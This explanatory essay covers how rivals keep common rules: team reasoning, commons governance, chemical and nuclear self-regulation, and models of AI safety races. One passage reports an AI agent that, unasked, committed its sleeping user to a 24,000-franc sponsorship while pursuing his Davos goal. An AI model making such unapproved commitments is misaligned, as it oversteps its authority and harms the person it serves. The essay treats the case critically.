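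Whether team reasoning survives a temptation to defect depends on the payoffs and on how common it is. In the dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, suppose each player has an independent chance ω of thinking as "we", and defects otherwise. If everyone who thinks as "we" cooperates, the average payoff is

8ω² + 5 × 2ω(1 − ω) + 6(1 − ω)² = 6 + 4ω² − 2ω.

If everyone defects, the group's payoff is 6, so cooperating is better for the group only when ω is above 1/2. In the first section's dilemma, however, where the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, a single defection leaves an average of 2.5, compared with 1 for mutual defection. Bacharach's team reasoner should therefore cooperate even with someone who will almost certainly defect. Sugden's would refuse without assurance that the other person will cooperate. Sugden's account seems a better model of how rivals behave.

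Gold and Sugden report that 40% to 50% of people typically cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma once, anonymously and for money. Bacharach thought such results suggested that some people see the game as a problem for "us" and others as a problem for "me". But in the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette combined, few subjects still cooperated in the first round once they had some experience of the game, if cooperation could not be an equilibrium. Strangers' willingness to think as a team may therefore fade quickly if nothing else supports it.

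### Keeping a group's purpose consistent

Once a group has a purpose, it needs to make decisions that are consistent with each other. Voting can produce inconsistent decisions even when each member's own judgments are consistent. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the example of three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

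| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Judge 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, majorities of a three-judge court find that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but another majority finds the defendant not liable, which contradicts a rule that all three judges accept. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent results for every set of consistent members if it gives members equal weight and settles each of several connected questions by the same formula, using only the members' answers to that question. The court could vote only on contract and breach and infer liability from the rule, but it would then hold the defendant liable against the opinion of two of its three judges.

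The problem can also build up over time. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, imagines a political party whose members vote in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence and in September to spend more on everything else. These votes don't add up to a coherent budget, even though each member may have one in mind. Pettit argues that a group has to let its past decisions constrain new ones if it wants anyone to believe in its purpose, even when most members would now vote the other way. A group that does this can pursue aims of its own, and List (2021) counts corporations, courts and states among such agents. A company can therefore be a party to a shared purpose. But if its board votes on each issue separately, it could approve a safety policy at one meeting and, at the next, a launch date that makes the policy impossible to follow.

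### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on reasons

Parties can also follow a common rule without sharing much of a purpose. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which citizens with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A believer may support religious freedom because she thinks forced faith is worthless, while an atheist supports it because he thinks people should run their own lives. Rawls contrasted this with a truce that each side keeps only because it is too weak to win. He thought toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century was such a truce, since either side would have imposed its faith if it had grown strong enough. An overlapping consensus can survive a change in power because each side values the principle itself.

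The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements require less. People agree on a particular decision or a fairly specific rule and leave the deeper reasons open. They might agree to protect endangered species, some because they believe humans have duties to nature and others because they hope to find new medicines. Such agreements are easier to reach but give little guidance in new cases. If a species clearly has no medical value, the two groups may disagree about whether to protect it. Pettit adds that groups which rely on these agreements still face the discursive dilemma, because their earlier decisions will eventually determine the answer to a new question, and the members may vote against that answer.

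### Two rival firms with one safety rule

Suppose two AI developers each refuse to release a model until outside testers have examined it. If each does so only because its customers insist, the firms are acting alike without sharing a purpose, like the people running from the rain. They would meet Bratman's conditions if each intended that both models be tested and adjusted its plans to make that happen, perhaps by sharing a testing method when the other ran into trouble. They could still compete for customers and have different reasons for testing, such as fear of lawsuits or of catastrophe. But firms have hierarchies, legal duties and staff turnover, which Bratman set aside. Their intentions would have to be built into budgets and procedures that outlast the executives who agreed to them.

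On Gilbert's account, a firm that publishes its own policy can repeal it on its own, even if the other firm's policy is identical. If the firms instead promise each other that they will both test, each needs the other's consent to withdraw and can object if the other breaks the promise. The right to object may not keep a firm from leaving when a lot of money is at stake, so the firms might also want a contract with penalties.

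Team reasoning raises the question of who "we" are. If the team is only the two firms and its aim is their combined profit, the best joint plan may be to skip the tests together or to raise prices. Team reasoning supports testing only if the firms make safety part of their common aim or include the public in the team. Each firm would also need assurance that the other would test. In Sugden's version, a firm could pledge to test as soon as its rival made the same pledge.

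An incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties accept a rule without settling the reasons for it, would be the easiest to reach. A firm worried about lawsuits and one worried about catastrophe could adopt the same rule for new models. They would probably disagree about a model that is dangerous but carries little legal risk. It would help to agree beforehand on who decides such cases, including whether a small update counts as a new model.

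### A person and an AI agent

An AI agent can pursue the goal that someone gives it and still act against that person's wishes. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. In Bratman's terms, Heyneman's and the agent's plans for reaching the goal did not mesh, because the agent never asked Heyneman about the sponsorship.

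Yao argues that today's agents create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They respond to feedback, divide goals into steps and keep track of context, but lack the intentions or commitments that people tend to assume they have. Yao says people who make this assumption supervise the agents less. Philosophers disagree about whether such systems could have real intentions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't bear commitments because any meaning in their outputs is derived rather than their own. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that these models satisfy key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation.

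Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, explain that researchers can model Bratman's account of shared intention as information processing, but suggest that Gilbert's requires conscious experience. Much of what makes joint work reliable doesn't depend on which account is right, because software can do it without human psychology. Software can check whether two plans are compatible, respond when one changes and keep a record that both sides can inspect. It can also search for the combination of actions that is best for a group, as a team reasoner does in Hi-Lo, or test a new decision for consistency with earlier ones.

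It is less clear what it would mean for software to owe someone something or to identify with a team. Commitments may not require consciousness, since courts hold companies to their contracts even though companies have no feelings. But a company has people who can be held responsible for a broken promise and assets that can compensate for it. The person or company that deploys an AI agent can take on that responsibility. Gilbert's rule that nobody may cancel a commitment alone would be a bad one for AI agents anyway, because a person should be able to stop an agent at any time.

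Spelling out the goal isn't a complete solution either. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) points out that people and agents may interpret an explicit goal differently, and that it can go out of date. A more detailed description of what Heyneman hoped to do in Davos might not have prevented the sponsorship deal, but a requirement to ask him before agreeing to any payment would have addressed the problem directly.

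## Which institutions have held rivals to a common rule?

Rivals who agree on a rule still have to keep it when they would gain by breaking it. Spanish farmers who share irrigation canals have managed this for centuries, while American chemical companies that adopted a common safety code in 1989 seem to have changed little because of it. Comparing such cases gives some idea of what a common rule for AI developers would need.

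### Why large groups do too little

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group usually won't act on a common interest, even if its members all agree on what they want and how to get it. He attributed this to collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they helped provide them. Many social scientists had previously taken it for granted that a group with a common interest would act on it.

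Suppose 100 equal firms would all benefit from research into preventing accidents, and every dollar of research saves the industry $10. A firm that contributes $10,000 saves the industry $100,000 but keeps only a hundredth of that, or $1,000, so it loses $9,000 by contributing, whatever the others do. Yet if all 100 firms contributed, each would pay $10,000 and save $100,000, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with 100 players.

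With only five firms, the same contribution would return $20,000 to the firm that made it, so each firm would gain by contributing even if the others did nothing. A member gains by paying alone if its share of the group's benefit exceeds the cost divided by the total benefit, which is 1/10 here. A firm with 30% of the benefit would therefore pay even in an industry with many firms. Olson called a group with such a member privileged. In an intermediate group, no member would pay alone, but the group is small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing, so they may succeed if they organize. In a latent group, nobody notices if one member doesn't contribute, and nobody has a reason to contribute.

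Even small groups tend to do too little for their shared benefit. If the returns on research diminish, each of the five firms will stop paying when another dollar saves the industry less than $5, although the group would gain from continuing until another dollar saved only $1. The largest member also tends to pay more than its share, because the others can rely on what it provides.

Olson's solution was selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member contributes. With 100 firms, a fine or a members-only service worth more than $9,000 would get each firm to pay its $10,000. States rely on such incentives too. Olson noted that no major state in modern history had been able to fund itself through voluntary payments, despite its citizens' patriotism, so states collect taxes.

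He also explained why some groups welcome new members while others can't tolerate a single outsider. Firms that lobby for a tax cut lose nothing when an outsider also benefits. But if firms restrict their output to raise prices, an outsider can expand and take their sales, so the arrangement may need every firm in the market.

### How users of shared resources govern themselves

Someone has to design and enforce selective incentives, and that work is itself a collective good. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) showed that some groups manage this work without an outside authority. She studied shared fisheries, forests, pastures and water supplies that their users could easily have ruined, and drew eight design principles from those that had lasted.

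1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Otherwise outsiders can take whatever the members save.
2. Rules that fit local conditions: limits on use suit the particular resource, and those who take more contribute more to its upkeep.
3. Participation: most people who have to follow the rules can help change them.
4. Monitoring: the people who check on the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
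5. Graduated sanctions: a first or minor offence brings a small penalty, and serious or repeated offences bring larger ones.
6. Conflict resolution: users have a quick, cheap way to settle disputes, including disputes about what a rule means.
7. The right to organize: the government doesn't challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Nested organization: in larger systems, small groups handle local matters and belong to bigger ones. Farmers on one branch of a canal, for example, may have their own body within an organization for the whole river.

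The irrigation systems around Valencia follow all eight of Ostrom's design principles. Farmers take water in a fixed order, and each one waiting for a turn can watch the one ahead, which makes much of the monitoring free. They also pay guards to patrol the canals, and a water court hears disputes in public every week. Surviving records from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system, show that officials imposed 499 fines in 1486, mostly of no more than a few pennies. Ostrom estimated that the town's roughly 1,000 households had 25,000 opportunities a year to take water illegally, and the books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8% of those opportunities. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the farmers obeyed the rule about 97% of the time.

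Small fines could work because most farmers were willing to comply as long as the others did. A guard who caught someone stealing also showed everyone else that cheats were likely to get caught. Ostrom found no real case in which users responded to a lapse as harshly as the grim trigger strategy requires. In the Japanese village of Yamanaka during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone stole wood from the common forest and knew that the others did too. But they tried to take no more than they desperately needed, inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, and the forest survived.

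The fishers of Mawelle, in Sri Lanka, had good rules for sharing their beach but failed to limit the number of nets. They took turns launching large nets from the beach, and with about 20 nets everyone had a fair chance at the best catches. A 1933 law limited the nets to those already in use, and officials registered 32 but didn't enforce the limit. A new road and an ice factory then helped raise the price of fish, and by 1945 there were 71 nets. In the 1960s, two faction leaders used their political connections to register 24 more, for a total of 108. The other fishers tried to restart the rotation before the new nets' turn came, which led to a brawl at sea. Police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets joined the rotation. By 1971, someone with a single share in one net could expect a profit in only about one year out of three. The fishers had understood the danger, but they couldn't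 keep newcomers out when politicians could overrule them.

Ostrom derived her principles from lasting cases that she had chosen because they lasted, so their fit with the principles proves little. The failures in her book are stronger evidence, since none met more than three of the eight principles. She still called the list speculative. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested it more broadly, examining 91 later studies and coding 77 cases for whether each principle was present and whether the users had managed the resource successfully. The review split each of three principles in two. The totals in the table differ because many studies didn't mention every principle.

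| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who the users are | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
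| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap conflict resolution | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Right to organize | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested organization | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Success was more common where a principle was present, and the link was significant at the 5% level for every principle except nested organization. Who the monitors answer to seems to matter even more than whether there are any. These are correlations, and causation can run in either direction. In one Indian study that Cox and colleagues discuss, villages with guards had forests in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when their forests were in trouble. Some critics also think the first principle is too rigid for herders, who often use overlapping grazing areas and negotiate access as they go.

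Ostrom's principles may not carry over to large companies. Her largest case had about 15,000 users, each case lay within a single country, and many users were neighbours who expected their children to farm the same land.

### A safety code without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful test of self-regulation because many firms stayed outside it. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans who viewed the industry unfavourably rose from 40% to 58%. Surveys found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 by making Responsible Care a condition of membership.

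The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, measured the programme's results using emissions reports that American factories had to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The companies included 130 programme members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, which owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and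 line of business, and averaged these scores for each company.

At the start, members were larger and better known than other companies, and they polluted more for their size and sector. After that, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that estimate relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The data therefore provide no evidence that the programme made its members improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down. The data also don't cover the codes' other aims, such as preventing accidents.

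Total emissions in the industry, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Members of Responsible Care improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began to improve faster, so the fall in members' emissions alone does not show that the programme worked. One possible reason for the difference is that the programme shifted outside pressure from its members to other firms.

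King and Lenox blame the lack of penalties. A heavy polluter has much to gain from looking responsible, and can adopt a code on paper without following it. They also note that the companies had come together to protect their reputation. A farmer who steals water leaves a neighbour's field dry, but a factory's pollution hurts other chemical companies mainly through public opinion, which a trade association can also try to improve with publicity. The industry later replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme that outsiders verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

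### How nuclear plants police each other

American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A panel appointed by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant. The results are confidential, but the utilities' chief executives see them. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where the executives see the plants ranked from best to worst.

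A bad inspection can also cost money. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists numerical grades and insurance rates among the reasons it works. The blogger Jack Devanney, a strong admirer of INPO, writes that a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get. That would be a powerful selective incentive in Olson's sense. Devanney adds that the federal Price-Anderson Act in effect makes nuclear plants insure one another, so each has a financial stake in how the others are run. They also share a political risk, since another serious accident could turn the public against every plant. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, refers to this shared danger.

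INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) explains, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. A badly run plant therefore faces something like Ostrom's graduated sanctions, from a poor grade and embarrassment before other executives to higher insurance premiums and finally a shutdown.

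Rees considered INPO a surprising success, but it inspected every American nuclear plant, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of government regulation, which limited competition between utilities and made it easier for them to help each other.

The nuclear industry remained interested in lighter oversight after it began regulating itself. In 2017, it proposed replacing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's engineering inspections with self-assessments, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* (2017). When a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore oil drilling in 2010, the commission's co-chairman said such a body should supplement strong federal regulation.

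### Which conditions frontier AI developers meet

These cases suggest that rivals are most likely to keep a common rule if they have clear membership, monitoring, graduated sanctions, shared exposure to harm and outside enforcement. King's later *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, from the Tuck School of Business, gives a similar list for industry programmes, including impartial checks and pressure from governments or campaigners. It adds that successful programmes have a forum for changing their rules. The structure of the AI industry meets only some of these conditions, whatever individual companies have promised.

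Membership is the most favourable condition for AI developers. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so those at the frontier can watch one another. A large developer might even gain by paying for safety research that all of them could use. But the developers can't stop a company just behind the frontier from catching up, much as the fishers of Mawelle couldn't keep out new nets. Such a company could ruin an agreement to slow down by taking the members' customers, though it would do little harm to shared research, since using the research takes nothing from the members.

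AI developers are much harder to monitor than farmers who share a canal. Rivals can test a model once it is released, but they can't see how a developer trains it or uses it internally. A nuclear utility could let another utility's engineers inspect its plant without much fear of losing customers, whereas an AI developer would reveal trade secrets to a competitor. Independent inspectors therefore seem more practical than peers. Monitors of a shared resource have been found to work best when they answer to its users. Farmers, for example, want strict guards because they lose any water that is stolen. But most of the people an unsafe AI model could harm are not AI developers, so inspectors who answered only to developers would have less reason to be strict.

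The industry has no existing system of graduated penalties either. Developers have little power over one another, and King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far companies can punish each other for breaking an agreement. Insurers, large customers or suppliers of computing power could provide selective incentives instead, for example by charging more to a developer that failed an inspection.

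AI developers are only partly exposed to each other's failures. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring public anger and strict laws down on all of them, as nuclear utilities feared after Three Mile Island. But a smaller failure might send customers to a competitor, and AI developers don't insure one another as nuclear utilities do.

Outside enforcement is the hardest condition for the AI industry as a whole to meet. The leading developers are based in rival countries, chiefly the United States and China, so no single regulator can close every one of them, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close any American reactor. A national regulator could still hold the companies within its reach to a common rule, but AI developers sell across borders, so the rule could put those companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors it doesn't bind. American nuclear plants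 could accept strict oversight without losing customers to foreign reactors.

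## Why might competition make AI developers less careful than they wish to be?

A company that had an AI market to itself would have good reasons to be careful. An accident could drive away customers, bring lawsuits and lead to strict regulation, and many of the company's staff would hate to harm anyone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition can outweigh these reasons. Careful development takes time because a developer has to test a system, study its likely effects and sometimes delay or abandon it. If being first is valuable, a company that spends this time may lose to one that doesn't. When every company cuts back on safety to keep up, they finish in much the same order as before but with more dangerous products. If they would all have preferred the safer race, they have a collective action problem.

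Economists and philosophers have built several models of such races. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

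A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and both know that team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.0. If both are completely safe, A wins by 0.5 and B gets nothing. B can win instead by cutting its safety level to just below 0.5, which would give it almost an even chance of a safe success. A then cuts its safety level to regain the lead, B cuts again, and so on until A's level has fallen to 0.5. They stop there because B could draw level only by abandoning all precautions, which would make disaster certain, and a certain disaster is worth nothing to B. A still wins, as it would have if neither team had cut safety, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero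 to 50%.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*, capped at 1. Closely matched teams are therefore the most dangerous. Lower enmity reduces the danger considerably. If *e* were 0.5 in the example, A could remain completely safe, since B would get 0.5 from A's success and slightly less from overtaking A.

The table shows the average chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and µ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

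| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The top row shows most clearly why extra teams add danger. A team that cuts its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.005, however many rivals it has. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With two teams, those are half of all cases, so the loss is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, and the team has no reason to cut. With five teams, they are only a fifth of cases, so the loss falls to 0.002, and each team keeps cutting until its safety level is 0.4.

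Information adds danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and two teams that know they are close cut safety to get ahead of each other. When teams know only their own capability, adding more teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. With *e* at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

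The result about information also depends partly on the rule that the tiniest lead wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes this rule and finds that states compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead matters more. So the 2013 model doesn't show that AI developers should always hide their progress from each other.

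### What each extra firm changes

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

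A much simpler version, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how this can happen. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of all the money spent on speed, and the chance of disaster is the fraction of the winner's budget that went to speed. A safe win gives the winner 1 and the others nothing, while a disaster gives every firm −1. With *n* firms, each does best by spending (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1) of its budget on speed if the others do the same.

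| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Average payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |

With five firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out while the other four carried on would get −0.29, because it would still suffer in a disaster and could no longer win. So it stays in. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar cutoff in their full model. Below a critical number of firms, AGI has a positive expected value for them, and above it they race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that since a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

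Competitive pressure could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it, and why they might sincerely want regulation that also binds their rivals. Another possible explanation for the warnings is that they can be good publicity.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In a market with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, so restricting access to computing power could backfire. The model also supports mergers in some circumstances, and a cautious public project that gives private firms less reason to hurry. A single firm can sometimes help by committing to go slower, provided its rivals believe it, because their best response is to slow down too.

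### When the harm falls on everyone

It seems natural to expect that a big enough danger would make rivals stop. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not if the harm would fall equally on all of them. In Tan's model, two rivals decide when to release an AGI worth *V*, which costs *I* to deploy. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise costs each rival *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

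- releasing first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- waiting while the other releases: −(1 − π)*D*

The term with *D* is the same in both lines, so the advantage of going first is π*V* − *I*, however bad the disaster would be. If π = 0.8, *V* = 20, *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, going first is worth 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 and waiting is worth −20. If *D* is ten times larger, the payoffs are −194 and −200, so going first is still better by 6.

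With the original *D* of 100, going first beats waiting once *V* exceeds 12.5, but going first has a positive value only when *V* exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where rivals release a system that they expect to leave them worse off. A larger *D* widens this region. For the two rivals together, release is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds 62.5, because a disaster hurts both.

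The effect is stronger if each developer thinks it is more careful than its rival. If a developer believes that its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with only 0.7, its expected loss from waiting is 30 instead of 20, and its advantage from going first grows from 6 to 16. Here *D* does matter, and a larger *D* gives the developer more reason to hurry. The people most worried about catastrophe could then have the strongest reason to race, if they trust themselves more than their competitors.

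The argument is weakest in its line for waiting, which assumes that the rival will release its system anyway. If both held back, each would get 0, which is much better than −14. That is why the prospect of a larger disaster can deter an attack in a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike may well survive. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, cooperation on AGI is stable when the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan acknowledges this result but replies that the model describes rivals who have not yet started to race. The disagreement is about whether a company that waits can expect its rival to wait too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can change speed as they go, and finds that they sometimes pause.

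Tan's result also depends on how much the loser gets. If the loser were guaranteed 40% of the prize in the example, neither rival would release before *V* reached 62.5, the level that is best for both together. Making a developer liable for 200 (twice *D*) if it causes a disaster would have the same effect, though Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral for the cost of global ruin. Real losers might also get something, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner could completely dominate everyone else.

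These models describe different reasons to hurry, and a developer could have all of them at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes impatience for the benefits, indifference to the risk imposed on others, and the wish to win the contest. Only the last depends on having a rival, so a company alone in the market could still move faster than the public would like.

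### Five factors that make cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote before most of these models appeared, and they were more interested in how companies could escape the problem. They defined cooperation as continuing to invest an acceptable amount in responsible development, which companies can do while competing on everything else. They identified five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate.

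The stag hunt from the first section can model two developers who each choose whether to be careful. If both are careful, each gets 4. A careless developer gets 3 whatever the other does, and one that is careful alone gets 0. A developer therefore does better on average by being careful only if it is more than 75% sure the other will be careful too.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
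|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each is more confident that the other will be careful | None | 75% |
| Shared upside | Both gain more if both are careful | 4 to 6 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs less | 0 to 2 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Being careless pays less if the other is careful | 3 to 1 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Both do worse if both are careless | 3 to 1 | 50% |

When customers pay more for safe systems, companies gain more from all being careful, and a company that is careful alone loses less. Fines and lawsuits reduce the advantage of carelessness. A close race increases it, because a small cut in safety could change who wins. Trust and incentives also affect each other. A company that sees its rival's incentives to be careful grow stronger has more reason to trust that rival, and may become more careful itself, which the rival can notice.

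Askell and colleagues count a worse shared outcome as a reason to cooperate, which seems to contradict Tan. The two differ on who suffers when only one company is careless. In the table's last row, the careful company still gets 0 when its rival is careless. If the rival's disaster made it lose 2 as well, the trust it needed would go back up to 75%. A shared danger encourages a company to be careful only to the extent that its own care reduces the danger.

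### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The study recruited 471 people online; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company competing against one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points in that round.

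| | Other chooses Safe | Other chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **Choose Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time would face a 30% risk.

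| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their appetite for risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, did choose Unsafe somewhat more often. But the groups took part at different times and differed in makeup (69% of the 10% group were South African, against 23% of the 60% group), and the difference in choices was not significant in the analysis that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

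In Fernández Domingos and Han's main analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had just done so. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind also raised the odds of an Unsafe choice, by about a third.

The finding about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), not significant in another (p = 0.11), and didn't hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves. When the analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, even the effect of the rival's move was less than half as large and narrowly missed significance. The researchers describe all these results as exploratory and caution that they don't establish causes. In theory, too, falling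 behind doesn't have to make a competitor reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the one behind isn't very capable, the one behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

People still chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though they could lose everything. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against someone who always chose Safe would win the whole prize by half a step, with only a 10% risk of a setback in a nine-round race. As in the 2013 model, the smallest lead was worth a great deal, which may have encouraged more risk-taking than a market where the runner-up also earns something.

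Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show how much more careful people would have been without one. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt rivals and the public. People might be more careful when others could suffer, or less careful when they don't bear all the harm themselves. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has since tested language models on the same game.

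### Do customers and courts reward caution?

Drug companies also gain from being first, but they don't generally race to sell untested medicines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield think this is because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. The same pressures could work on AI developers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), which takes catastrophic risks seriously, also says that competition doesn't always reduce safety, and that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can change the outcome.

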